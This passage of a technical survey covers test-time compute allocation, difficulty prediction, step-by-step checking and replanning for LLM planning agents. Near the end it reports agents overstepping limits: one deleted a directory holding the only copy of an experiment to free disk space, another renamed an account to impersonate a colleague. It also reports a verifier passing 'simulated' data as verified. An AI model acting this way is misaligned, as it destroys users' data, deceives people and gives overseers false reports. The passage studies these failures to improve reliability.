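Here $\lambda$ acts as a cutoff that rises when the budget is tight. In the example $\lambda$ is about 0.028, and the formula gives 1.9, 7.1 and 0 attempts. At that value, an instance with a pass rate below about 0.028 gets no attempts, and one with a pass rate of about 0.07 would get the most, nearly 13. The number of attempts therefore rises with difficulty up to a peak, then falls to zero. Bae doesn't claim the formula as new, since researchers on the theory of search had worked out closely related results by the 1950s.

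With a sound verifier, the agent can stop working on an instance as soon as it has a valid plan. The table compares the average number of instances solved with nine attempts.

| | Same treatment for all | Uses the pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts fixed in advance | 1.69 | 1.91 |
| Agent checks each plan and stops when one is valid | 1.81 | 1.99 |

In the bottom row, "same treatment" means *round-robin*, in which the agent gives every unsolved instance one attempt in turn. An agent that knows the pass rates instead works on the easiest unsolved instance until it succeeds, then moves to the next. The hardest instance comes last but still gets nearly five attempts on average, the most of the three, because the other two rarely need all nine.

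### When "harder gets more" works

Bae surveyed 221 papers on methods that use different amounts of inference computation for different inputs. Most of the methods vary something other than the number of attempts, such as the length of reasoning. Of the 46 papers that vary the number of attempts and specify whether harder inputs get more or fewer, 32 give harder inputs more. Thirteen papers met a strict definition of "harder gets more", which excludes any method that stops early on hopeless inputs. Bae used language models for much of the screening and classification, and therefore treats 13 as a rough lower bound.

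To test such rules, Bae replayed stored attempts by open models on mathematics and programming problems, with an average of 16 attempts per problem and no verifier to stop early. Bae gave each rule the true pass rates, which no real system would have. The best rule gives each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. The last column shows how much of the best possible gain over an equal split this rule achieved.

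| Model and problems | Average pass rate | Best possible gain (points) | Share the rule achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, competition mathematics | 0.013 | 8.4 | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, competitive programming | 0.021 | 4.8 | 1% |
| Llama-3-70B, competitive programming | 0.074 | 6.0 | 2% |
| Gemma-2B, competition mathematics | 0.093 | 7.4 | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B, competition mathematics | 0.268 | 6.3 | 50% |
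| Llama-3-70B, competition mathematics | 0.479 | 7.6 | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | 0.768 | 1.9 | 93% |

The rule fails on hard sets because nearly every problem hits the cap, so the rule divides attempts almost equally. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of success, and many problems in these sets need more attempts than the budget allows.

A builder can roughly tell which case applies by multiplying the average number of attempts by the average pass rate. In Bae's tests, the rule achieved at least half of the possible gain when this product was 4 or more, and at most 13% when it was 1.5 or less. No test fell in between. Eight of the 13 papers report enough to estimate the product. In five of them, it is between about 4 and 17 in the easier settings, so their rules were probably close to optimal there. An agent with a 5% pass rate and ten attempts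 per instance has a product of 0.5, well inside the range where the rule failed.

### Knowing which instances are solvable

When a verifier is available, the agent can choose its next instance after every attempt. Bae tested three standard policies for this choice. One is Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible pass rates for each unsolved instance, draws one value at random from each range, and attempts the instance with the highest draw. After a failure, it lowers that instance's range.

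Without information to tell the instances apart, no policy beat round-robin by more than 0.3 percentage points. Bae then gave the policies another model's past results on the same problems. On the hardest set, where Pythia-1.4B attempted competition mathematics, round-robin solved 14% of the problems, while Thompson sampling with past results from the related Pythia-6.9B solved 27%. The other two policies did about equally well with the same results, so the gain came from information about which problems were solvable.

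The same kind of information can hurt performance on easier problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 91% of one set of problems with round-robin, and using a larger model's history lowered that by 4.2 points. Only hard problems were left to solve, and the history diverted attempts away from them. Bae removed the loss by giving the history less weight.

The gain also depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. With Pythia-1.4B, it was 11.1 points with a perfect verifier, 6.7 points when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and 0.6 points when it accepted 5%. Over 16 attempts, a verifier with $f$ = 5% has a 56% chance of accepting at least one wrong answer to a hopeless problem. The system then treats the problem as solved, so even round-robin stops spending attempts on it, and better information can save few additional attempts. Wrongly rejecting 20% of correct answers hardly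 affected the gain.

These results cover mathematics, code and formal proofs, not agent plans. The largest gain comes from a very small, old model, and Bae leaves open whether frontier reasoning models would gain as much. The history also has to come from the same inputs, which suits a company that runs the same test set on every new version of its agent, but not a travel assistant that seldom gets exactly the same request twice. The analysis assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't cover revision with feedback.

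### Methods that adapt to difficulty

Agents can also vary how they search, how long they reason or which model they use. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which many later papers build on, found that the best way to use extra computation depends on how difficult the prompt is. Choosing the method by difficulty made the computation more than four times as efficient as Best-of-N. With equal computation, a small model could also outperform one 14 times its size, but only on problems where the small model already had some success. The efficiency figure leaves out the computation needed to estimate difficulty, which a working agent would also have to perform.

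Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* that the best method also depends on the reward model. A reward model trained on one model's answers often scores another model's answers inaccurately. A developer who copies a published setup but changes the planner may therefore need a different search method.

**Number of samples.** Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, worked with majority voting, in which the system submits the most common answer. For each question $x$ they choose the number of samples $b$ that maximises

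$$\text{Acc}(x, b) - \lambda\, C(b)$$

where $\text{Acc}(x,b)$ is the chance that the vote gives the right answer, $C(b)$ is the cost, and $\lambda$ is again a price. They raise or lower $\lambda$ until the average cost fits the budget.

With an average budget of three samples per question, the best allocation gave only one sample to 63–69% of competition mathematics questions. Most of the remaining budget went to a minority of questions, mostly of medium difficulty, on which voting raised accuracy from about 35% with one sample to about 90% with 16. The upside-down U therefore appears here too. With DeepSeek-V3 and the same budget, a classifier that predicted the best allocation reached 57.5% accuracy, compared with 53.4% for randomly chosen numbers of samples. Voting is less useful for plans because two valid plans for one instance may look completely different.

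In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model choose the reasoning tools, search method and search width for each mathematics problem. The system did this ten times per problem, and a process reward model picked the final answer. Accuracy on 500 problems rose from 43.8% to 65.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.2% to 81.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The gains were smaller at the hardest of five difficulty levels, where the reward model was less reliable.

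Most of this improvement came from repetition and selection. With one round, adaptive choice raised Qwen's accuracy to only 74.2%. A fixed setup that generated five chains of reasoning and kept the one with the best score also reached 81.4%. Bilal and colleagues report that their system uses computation more efficiently than fixed setups, but their comparison is with a setup that generates 100 chains per problem. Here, adaptive choice mainly spares the builder from finding a good fixed setup by trial and error.

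Many models let the user limit the number of reasoning tokens, but this is a weak control. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested it on multiple-choice questions. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.74 points, while raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added between 0.48 and 2.10 points across four model families. At a medium setting, the models used only 7–20% of their available tokens, so a higher limit often changed nothing. Planning problems may need far more reasoning than these questions, but it still makes sense to record how many tokens the model uses before paying for a higher limit.

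Models also divide a shared budget poorly on their own. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models an exam with one token budget and questions of different difficulty and point value. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, used many tokens on the early ones and ignored how many points each was worth. Telling them to plan their time spread the effort more evenly, but they still didn't favour the questions with the most points for the effort. An agent given eight errands in one prompt could likewise use up its budget on the first few, so a program outside the model should limit how much it uses on each.

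**Choice of model.** The evidence closest to agent planning comes from robots. *DIRECT* (Dao, Ganai and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which one model turns a scene and an instruction into a sequence of commands, and a second model carries them out. On a simulated benchmark, Qwen3-VL 8B without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning version on 44% of tasks, while taking less than 2% of the reasoning version's time.

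DIRECT is a router, a small program that picks a planner before any planning starts. It converts the image and the instruction into lists of numbers and predicts how well each planner would do and how many resources it would use. It then picks the planner that would use the fewest resources among those whose predicted quality is close enough to the best. This takes 20 to 50 milliseconds.

| Planners | Fast planner | Reasoning planner | DIRECT |
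|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, simulation | 31.6% in 1.9 s | 48.3% in 121 s | 47.5% in 82 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash, simulation | 61.2% in 1.9 s | 64.2% in 15.9 s | 64.8% in 8.5 s |
| Qwen3.5 9B, real robot packing groceries | 47.6% in 2.2 s | 90.5% in 19.6 s | 95.2% in 6.9 s |

In the grocery test, the robot packed items from heaviest to lightest, and DIRECT chose a planner again after each step, so it could use the fast planner for obvious steps and the reasoning planner for ambiguous ones. The scores match 19 and 20 successes out of 21, so DIRECT may lead the reasoning planner by only one step, but it saves a lot of time. The simulation results are somewhat optimistic, because Dao and colleagues tried many router designs and report the best.

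Larger models and longer memories also helped only on some tasks. Replacing a 9-billion-parameter planner with a 27-billion-parameter one raised success at folding from 36% to 100%, but the smaller planner already succeeded every time at putting objects in place and took about half as long. Training the router requires running every planner on every training task, and doing so again whenever the set of planners changes.

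### PlanGEN's selection agent

PlanGEN, which runs three search methods with the same scorer, includes an agent that chooses among them. The system first writes a plan and scores it. If the score is too low, the selection agent picks Best-of-N, Tree of Thoughts or REBASE to produce a new plan, and the process repeats until a plan scores high enough.

Parmar and colleagues base the choice on a formula for *bandit* problems, named after slot machines, in which a player has to find the best machine while still paying to play the others. The agent picks the method $a$ with the highest value of

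$$\frac{R(a)}{N(a)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(T+1)}{N(a)}} + \frac{\lambda_0}{1+T}\,\text{Prior}(a) + \frac{\alpha_d}{N(a)+1} + \alpha_r S(a)$$

where $N(a)$ is how often the agent has picked the method, $T$ is the total number of picks, and $\lambda_0$, $\alpha_d$ and $\alpha_r$ are fixed weights.

- The first term is the method's average score so far, where $R(a)$ is the sum of its scores from the verification agent.
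- The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for methods that the agent has rarely tried.
- $\text{Prior}(a)$ is a rating from 0 to 1. A language model reads the problem and any feedback, then judges how well the method suits them.
- The fourth term, the diversity bonus, also favours methods that the agent has used less.
- $S(a)$ is a recovery score, which rewards a method for doing well after earlier failures.

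Only the prior, which is the model's rating, depends on the instance itself. At the first pick the other terms are equal for all three methods, so the rating determines the choice. Its weight shrinks with every pick, and by the hundredth it is a hundredth of its initial value. If the counts run across a whole evaluation, as the description suggests, later choices depend almost entirely on how the methods did on other instances. The agent would then be much less sensitive to the difficulty of each instance than its purpose implies.

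Adding the selection agent to a verification-only version of PlanGEN raised accuracy from 56.1% to 59.3% on calendars and from 35.4% to 41.2% on trips, with little change on meetings. Removing the diversity and recovery terms lowered accuracy by about 3.5%. However, using Best-of-N on every instance was slightly more accurate than selection, at 60.7% on calendars and 41.6% on trips. The agent chose Tree of Thoughts 69% of the time on these tasks and Best-of-N only 20%, although Tree of Thoughts was the weakest of the three methods on meetings and trips.

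The results by complexity are more favourable to selection:

| Task | Simple instances | Intermediate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendars | Tree of Thoughts best | Best-of-N best | Selection best |
| Meetings | Best-of-N best | Best-of-N best | Selection best |
| Trips | Best-of-N and selection best | Best-of-N and selection best | Best-of-N and selection best |

Every method did poorly on the most complex meetings and trips, so a better choice of method could gain little there. Selection's lead on complex calendars may also come partly from extra computation, because an instance whose plans keep scoring badly goes through more rounds. Selection beat all three single methods on GPQA, with 59.6% against 57.1% for REBASE, but the difference is only five questions out of 198.

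Choosing between methods helps only if different methods succeed on different instances and the agent can predict which method will succeed on a given instance. A builder can check the first condition by running every method on the same test instances and counting the instances that only one method solves. If Best-of-N solves nearly every instance that the other methods solve, no selector can solve many more instances than Best-of-N alone.

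### Predicting difficulty

Bae compared several ways of predicting which problems a model can solve. The second column gives the rank correlation between predicted and true pass rates, which is 1 if the prediction ranks the problems perfectly and about 0 if it is useless. The third gives the change in problems solved when Thompson sampling replaces round-robin, with an average of 16 attempts.

| Source of the prediction | Rank correlation | Change (points) |
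|---|---|---|
| Word statistics of the problem text | 0.05–0.23 | none or a loss |
| Features and ratings from small language models | 0.10–0.46 | −2.1 to −0.1 |
| Ratings of the text by Gemini and Claude | 0.36–0.58 | −0.1 to +1.7 |
| A dissimilar model's earlier results | 0.42 | −1.1 |
| 16 new attempts by a smaller model, with their cost counted | not reported | −4.2 to −1.7 |
| A related model's earlier results | 0.69–0.93 | +3.4 to +13.7 |

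Thompson sampling broke even on these problems at a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4, so most of the low-compute predictions were not worth using. A small model's attempts did not distinguish hard problems from impossible ones, because it almost never solved the hard ones either.

The difficulty ratings by Gemini and Claude look more promising for a builder who uses a strong planner. They matched the pass rates of Llama-3-70B quite well, at 0.77–0.81, but those of the tiny Pythia models poorly, at 0.36–0.40. Strong models seem to be better at rating difficulty for other strong models than for weak ones.

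Zhai and colleagues appear to contradict the poor result for text features. Their classifier uses 15 simple text features, such as question length and whether the question contains a fraction, plus a rough measure of the model's uncertainty. They report that it chose the best number of samples 91–99% of the time, but one sample is the best choice for most questions. In a separate test, the classifier was right 82% of the time, while always choosing one sample would have been right about 75% of the time.

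Even that test may overstate how well the classifier performs. Its 1,800 cases combine only 200 questions with three models and three budgets, and Zhai and colleagues split the cases at random. Unless they kept all the cases of a question together, the classifier had probably seen most test questions during training with another model or budget. It would then have been using past runs on the same question, the one source that worked well for Bae. In the main results, accuracy also varied by only about 0.1 points between random splits, and it should vary far more in a test on 40 unseen questions.

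DIRECT is better evidence that a system can predict difficulty before it starts. Its tasks belong to recognisable types, such as sorting books or folding cloth, and the router may mainly be learning which types need reasoning. Many planning agents could predict difficulty in a similar way. If a planner solves 95% of two-city trips and 10% of ten-city trips in a pilot test, the number of cities is a useful predictor, even though size is a poor guide to difficulty in general.

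The agent's own first attempts are another source, and they require no extra compute because any of them might succeed. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations (2026)* describes a system that gives every question a small number of attempts, removes those it has solved, and spends the rest of the budget on the others. But a few failures are weak evidence about a single instance. An instance with a pass rate of 0.3 fails four times in a row 24% of the time, so an agent that gave up after four failures would abandon about a quarter of such instances.

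### When to stop, change method or hand over

Each failure makes success on the next attempt less likely, because it suggests that the instance is one of the hard ones. Suppose half of the instances have a pass rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.01, and the agent can't tell which is which. The chance of success is 25.5% on the first attempt, 6.6% after three failures, and 4.0% after four.

Suppose also that a person or a solver can finish any instance at cost $h$, and an attempt costs $c$. With a sound verifier, another attempt is worth making only while its chance of success is above $c/h$. If an attempt costs 5 cents and a person's help costs $1, the limit is 5%, so the agent should hand the instance over after four failures. If the help costs $10, the limit is 0.5%, and the agent should keep trying because even the hard instances have a higher chance of success. A deadline may force it to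 stop sooner.

This calculation applies to repeating the same method. If the failed plans all share one mistake, changing the method may help more than another attempt. The system in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* changes the prompt for unsolved questions by adding similar questions from the same set, with its answers. In a test on GPQA with equal numbers of attempts, prompts built from similar questions raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 72.7% to 75.8% after two attempts, and after eight from 85.9% to 87.9%, a gain of only four questions.

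The full system used the answer key to decide which questions it had solved. A planning agent would need a sound verifier for this, or it might use its own invalid plans as examples. Worked solutions may also help less with plans than with science questions. In Kumar and Cohen's grid experiments, single-step corrections helped far more than complete solutions.

A solver is the better next step when the constraints are already in a formal language and the pilot test shows that the solver handles the task well. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, for example, the classical planner LAMA solved about twice as many Rovers instances as Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Rovers, the agent should try LAMA first and use the model for the instances LAMA doesn't solve.

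A solver can also prove that an instance has no valid plan, which repeated attempts cannot do. Such an instance has a pass rate of zero, and to the agent it looks the same as one with a pass rate of 0.001. When a solver proves that the three-friend instance has no solution, the agent can stop and ask the user whether to drop Andrew or shorten a meeting. Without a solver, the agent should give the user the best plan it found and the constraint it kept breaking. The user can often resolve the problem in seconds, for instance by asking Joseph to stay 15 minutes longer.

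## Carrying the plan out over many steps

A valid plan can still fail when the agent carries it out. The agent may book the wrong hour, misread a confirmation or lose track of which steps it has finished, and a longer plan gives it more chances to make such mistakes.

### How small errors add up

In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability $p$, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the run. The agent then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. With 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy, it does so 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same equation for the number of steps $H$ that an agent can complete with probability $s$:

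$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent has an even chance of completing a plan of $H = 69$ steps at 99% accuracy per step, and of $H = 693$ steps at 99.9%. On a test of single steps, these two accuracies would look almost the same.

A check after every step can produce the same improvement. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

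The model's assumptions are all doubtful, though. Agents can repair some errors without a separate check. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs by agents working in a computer terminal and found that in 39–44% of the runs it classified, the agent made an error and then fixed it.

 

However, successful runs give too optimistic a picture. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents that fixed software, operated a terminal or analysed biological data. After its first mistake, an agent still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. At that rate of recovery, the 37% in the simple model becomes 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.305, or about 56%. Recovery depended largely on feedback from the environment.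 Software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered because the environment revealed those mistakes, whereas terminal agents tended to notice a mistake and stay stuck.

Errors also come in streaks. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. This doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a difficult run may contain more errors throughout.

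Finally, errors can cluster in a few hard steps. If 98 steps of a 100-step plan never fail and the other two each fail half the time, average step accuracy is 99%, but the agent completes the plan only 25% of the time. Errors that cluster in certain instances have the opposite effect. If the agent never makes an error on half the instances and has 98% accuracy per step on the rest, the average is again 99%, but the agent completes 57% of runs. Average step accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for testing complete runs of the length the agent will face.

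### Execution with the planning removed

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan them or because they can't carry them out. Their test requires no planning because it gives the model the plan, a series of five-letter words. The prompt also supplies all the knowledge the model needs, in a dictionary that gives each word a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

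The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

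Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. This might be because longer prompts make a model less accurate whatever they contain, or because a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so that earlier mistakes weren't counted again.

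Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy fell as the number of errors in the history rose, and greater size didn't prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. One plausible cause is that models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after many wrong sums another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

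Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have led them to favor correct answers over likely continuations. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the history from the prompt helped models without reasoning too, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

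Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering without reasoning first, could not add more than six. These are 2025 models, so the figures are mainly useful for showing how much reasoning helps.

An agent's mistakes can do more lasting damage than a wrong sum, which leaves the dictionary unchanged. If an agent deletes the wrong file, it has to continue without that file, however carefully it reasons afterwards. Errors still came in streaks in the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, which included GPT-5 and other frontier models.

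### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length.

Each model call made one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. For each step, the system kept sampling answers until one had three more votes than any other. If a single answer is correct with probability $p$, and all errors produce the same wrong alternative, the correct answer wins with probability

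$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

where $k$ is the required lead. Suppose $p$ is 99.9%. Without voting, the chance of completing a million steps is practically zero. With a lead of two votes it is about 35%, and with a lead of three about 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long runs need few extra votes per step.

The system also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, and discarding both sorts made it less likely that two answers to the same step would both be wrong. This matters because a mistake that most answers share will win the vote. One step took 18 rounds of voting before the correct move had a large enough lead.

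The result shows reliable execution of a known procedure. The researchers supplied the strategy, which determines the correct move in every position, and had already divided the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues also distinguish the insight needed to find a strategy from the execution needed to follow it.

Voting on steps could easily fail on the eight-friend instance. After Ben, the agent must go to Hugo, but most samples might choose Chloe because she leaves earlier. If so, adding more votes would make the wrong choice more likely to win.

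Voting can fail even when the model has the strategy. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution methods for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. On large Checker Jumping puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most steps but got a few steps wrong more than half the time. With 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle by voting on single steps.

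Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to look ahead when several samples disagree about a move. The model writes out the next eight steps, both from the current position and from the one before it, and the system chooses the disputed move by a vote among these longer sequences. Writing out later steps can reveal that an early one leads to a contradiction. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the 15-checker puzzle in every run. The hard steps also differed between models, so a second model might help where the first keeps making the same mistake.

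For a routine procedure, writing a program is usually simpler than voting on every step. In *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in a survival game, the stronger agents increasingly wrote and revised programs to control their characters, while the weaker ones mostly issued commands one at a time.

### Planning while acting

An agent plans *offline* when it writes the whole plan before acting, and *online* when it plans, acts and observes in turn. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared the two on 50 instances from five domains. Three were the classical domains Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper (where a robot carries balls between rooms). The other two were new, and involved assigning network traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds. Forty instances had a valid plan, and the other ten had none, to test whether a model would notice.

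The language models read each instance in plain English, while a hidden PDDL model determined which actions were applicable and whether the goal was met. In the offline setting, the language model returned a complete plan. In the online setting, it could use tools to read the rules, inspect the current state or act, and a single inapplicable action ended the episode.

The study tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model attempted every instance once with each of six offline prompting strategies and three online agent designs, for a total of 1,800 episodes. The table covers seven of these nine methods and shows the share of solvable instances solved with each.

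| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline: direct answer | 12.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Offline: step-by-step reasoning | 27.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 62.5% |
| Offline: subgoals first, then plan | 17.5% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 65.0% |
| Offline: Tree of Thoughts | 17.5% | 42.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
| Online: one reasoned action at a time | 7.5% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
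| Online: with a memory of lessons | 7.5% | 35.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Online: with a critic | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% |

GPT-4o had the best results, 78% offline and 40% online. The environment doesn't explain the drop, because online planning should have been at least as easy. An agent could have read the whole instance with four calls, written a complete plan and carried it out, and every successful offline plan would have fitted within the limit on calls.

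The agents inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the episodes in which they acted, they never inspected it. Inapplicable actions caused 84% of the failures on solvable instances. Many of these failures were avoidable, because inspecting the state would have shown that the action was impossible.

But a lack of inspection can't explain why the agents did worse than offline planners, which never inspect anything. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the more likely reason is that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan. This favours writing and checking a whole plan first whenever the agent has enough information, then updating it from observations.

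None of the four models reasons at length, so these results don't extend to frontier models. Sun and colleagues found GPT-5 almost equally good at complete plans and next steps, which suggests that the gap may be much smaller for newer models, although their test didn't end a run after one illegal action. With only 40 solvable instances and one run per method, the October study found no statistically reliable differences between prompting strategies. The drop from offline to online planning is better supported, because it appeared in all four models and all five domains.

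### Where to put the checks

Checking after every step catches errors early but requires many checks, while checking only at the end can waste a whole run. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each independently correct 99% of the time, and a perfect check sends the agent back to the last point that passed. The agent would execute about 273 steps on average if it checked only at the end of each run. If it checked after every step, it would execute about 101 steps and run as many checks.

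| Agent checks | Steps carried out, on average | Checks, on average |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 101 | 101 |
| After every 10 steps | 111 | 11 |
| Only at the end | 273 | 2.7 |

If a check takes as much compute as a step, checking every 10 steps is nearly optimal. Checks with a program like VAL take almost no compute, so the agent might as well check every step.

Another reason to check runs in short stretches is that language models are bad at finding errors in long ones. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in a run. The best located it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of runs. Training can help. Rahman and colleagues trained a verifier with 4 billion parameters that located mistakes better than the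 frontier models did. Using it to choose among several complete runs by the same agent raised success on a terminal benchmark from 81.8% to 90.2%. Choosing among runs only works where the agent can try a task several times without lasting effects.

A natural place for a check is the end of a subtask. In VeriMAP, the system that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, the planner writes the checks along with the plan:

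1. The planner divides the task into subtasks, names the inputs and outputs of each one, and writes its checks in Python or plain English.
2. A cheaper model carries out each subtask without seeing the whole task.
3. The system runs the checks, and the subtask passes only if all of them succeed.
4. After a failure, the cheaper model tries again with the error report, up to three attempts in total.
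5. If the subtask still fails, the planner sees the record of what happened and writes a new plan. The system allows up to five rounds.

One mathematics problem shows why specific checks can help. It asks which value of $x$ can never solve the following equation, whatever the value of $a$:

$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0$$

The cheaper model answered −2 and 2. A general reviewer in a comparison system accepted the same answer. VeriMAP's planner had written a check that substitutes each value into the equation, and this check showed that −2 is always a solution. The model gave the correct answer, 2, on its next attempt.

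The overall gains were less impressive. The table compares VeriMAP, which used GPT-4.1 to plan and GPT-4o-mini to carry out the subtasks, with other set-ups on difficult programming and mathematics problems.

| Method | BigCodeBench-Hard | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone, with tools | 36.5% | 40.8% |
| Subtasks with a general reviewer | 28.4% | 29.0% |
| VeriMAP without replanning | 31.1% | 32.0% |
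| VeriMAP | 40.5% | 41.2% |

VeriMAP clearly beat the general reviewer, and replanning added about nine points on both sets. But VeriMAP did only slightly better than GPT-4.1 working alone. With o3 as planner, its lead on Olympiads grew to 9.8 points. On a question-answering set, however, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.4% alone and 64.6% as VeriMAP's planner, so dividing a task into subtasks can also lower scores.

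The checks were often wrong. The published figures imply that VeriMAP accepted about 94% of its wrong final answers on Olympiads and 39% on BigCodeBench-Hard. This is partly because the loop retries rejected answers until something passes. The planner also writes both the plan and the checks, so if it misunderstands the task, a wrong answer can pass every check.

### When to replan

An agent needs a new plan when the remaining steps can no longer reach the goal, which can happen long before any step fails. If a check fails only because a website timed out, the agent can try the step again and keep its plan.

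A good time to recheck the remaining plan is after every observation that differs from what the plan assumed. In the eight-friend instance, suppose a delay makes the agent reach Hugo at 11:25 instead of 11:15. It can still meet Hugo, Chloe, Dev, Eva and Farid in full, but its meeting with Gita would end at 18:10, ten minutes after Gita leaves. An agent that checks only its next action won't notice this until the end of the afternoon, whereas one that runs the remaining plan through the verifier at 11:25 finds the problem at once. No other order of the remaining meetings works by then, but the user can still ask Hugo to accept 50 minutes instead of 60, which would put the day back on schedule.

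Replanning fails when the agent keeps the mistaken belief that caused the problem. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the largest group of runs, errors typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

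Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem returned in another form. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often replanning works. Wang and colleagues also had no human annotations of their own to compare with Claude's. The pattern still suggests that before replanning, an agent should look at the current state again and list the facts the old plan relied on, with the source of each.

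An agent can also return to an earlier point, but this often isn't enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made it again.

The environment also has to return to its earlier state. As *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out, revising a decision in the prompt doesn't reverse what the agent has already changed. Its system, ReTRAIL, abandons an unproductive branch, rewinds the environment and continues with notes on what went wrong. This suits a software sandbox, where a program can restore every file, but some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

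### Actions that the agent cannot undo

Checking an action afterwards is too late if the agent can't undo it. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished the project, so the benchmark counted the run as a success.

Even a reversible action may do harm if nobody notices it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. It never restored the account's name. A rule against changing user accounts would have stopped it at the first mistake.

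An agent that restores an earlier state after paying for something may pay again. Conventional software prevents this by giving each request a unique key and ignoring repeats. A language model rewrites the request each time, so the details may change and the key may no longer match. The record of completed payments therefore has to be kept outside the part of the system that the agent rewinds, and the agent has to check it before every new payment.

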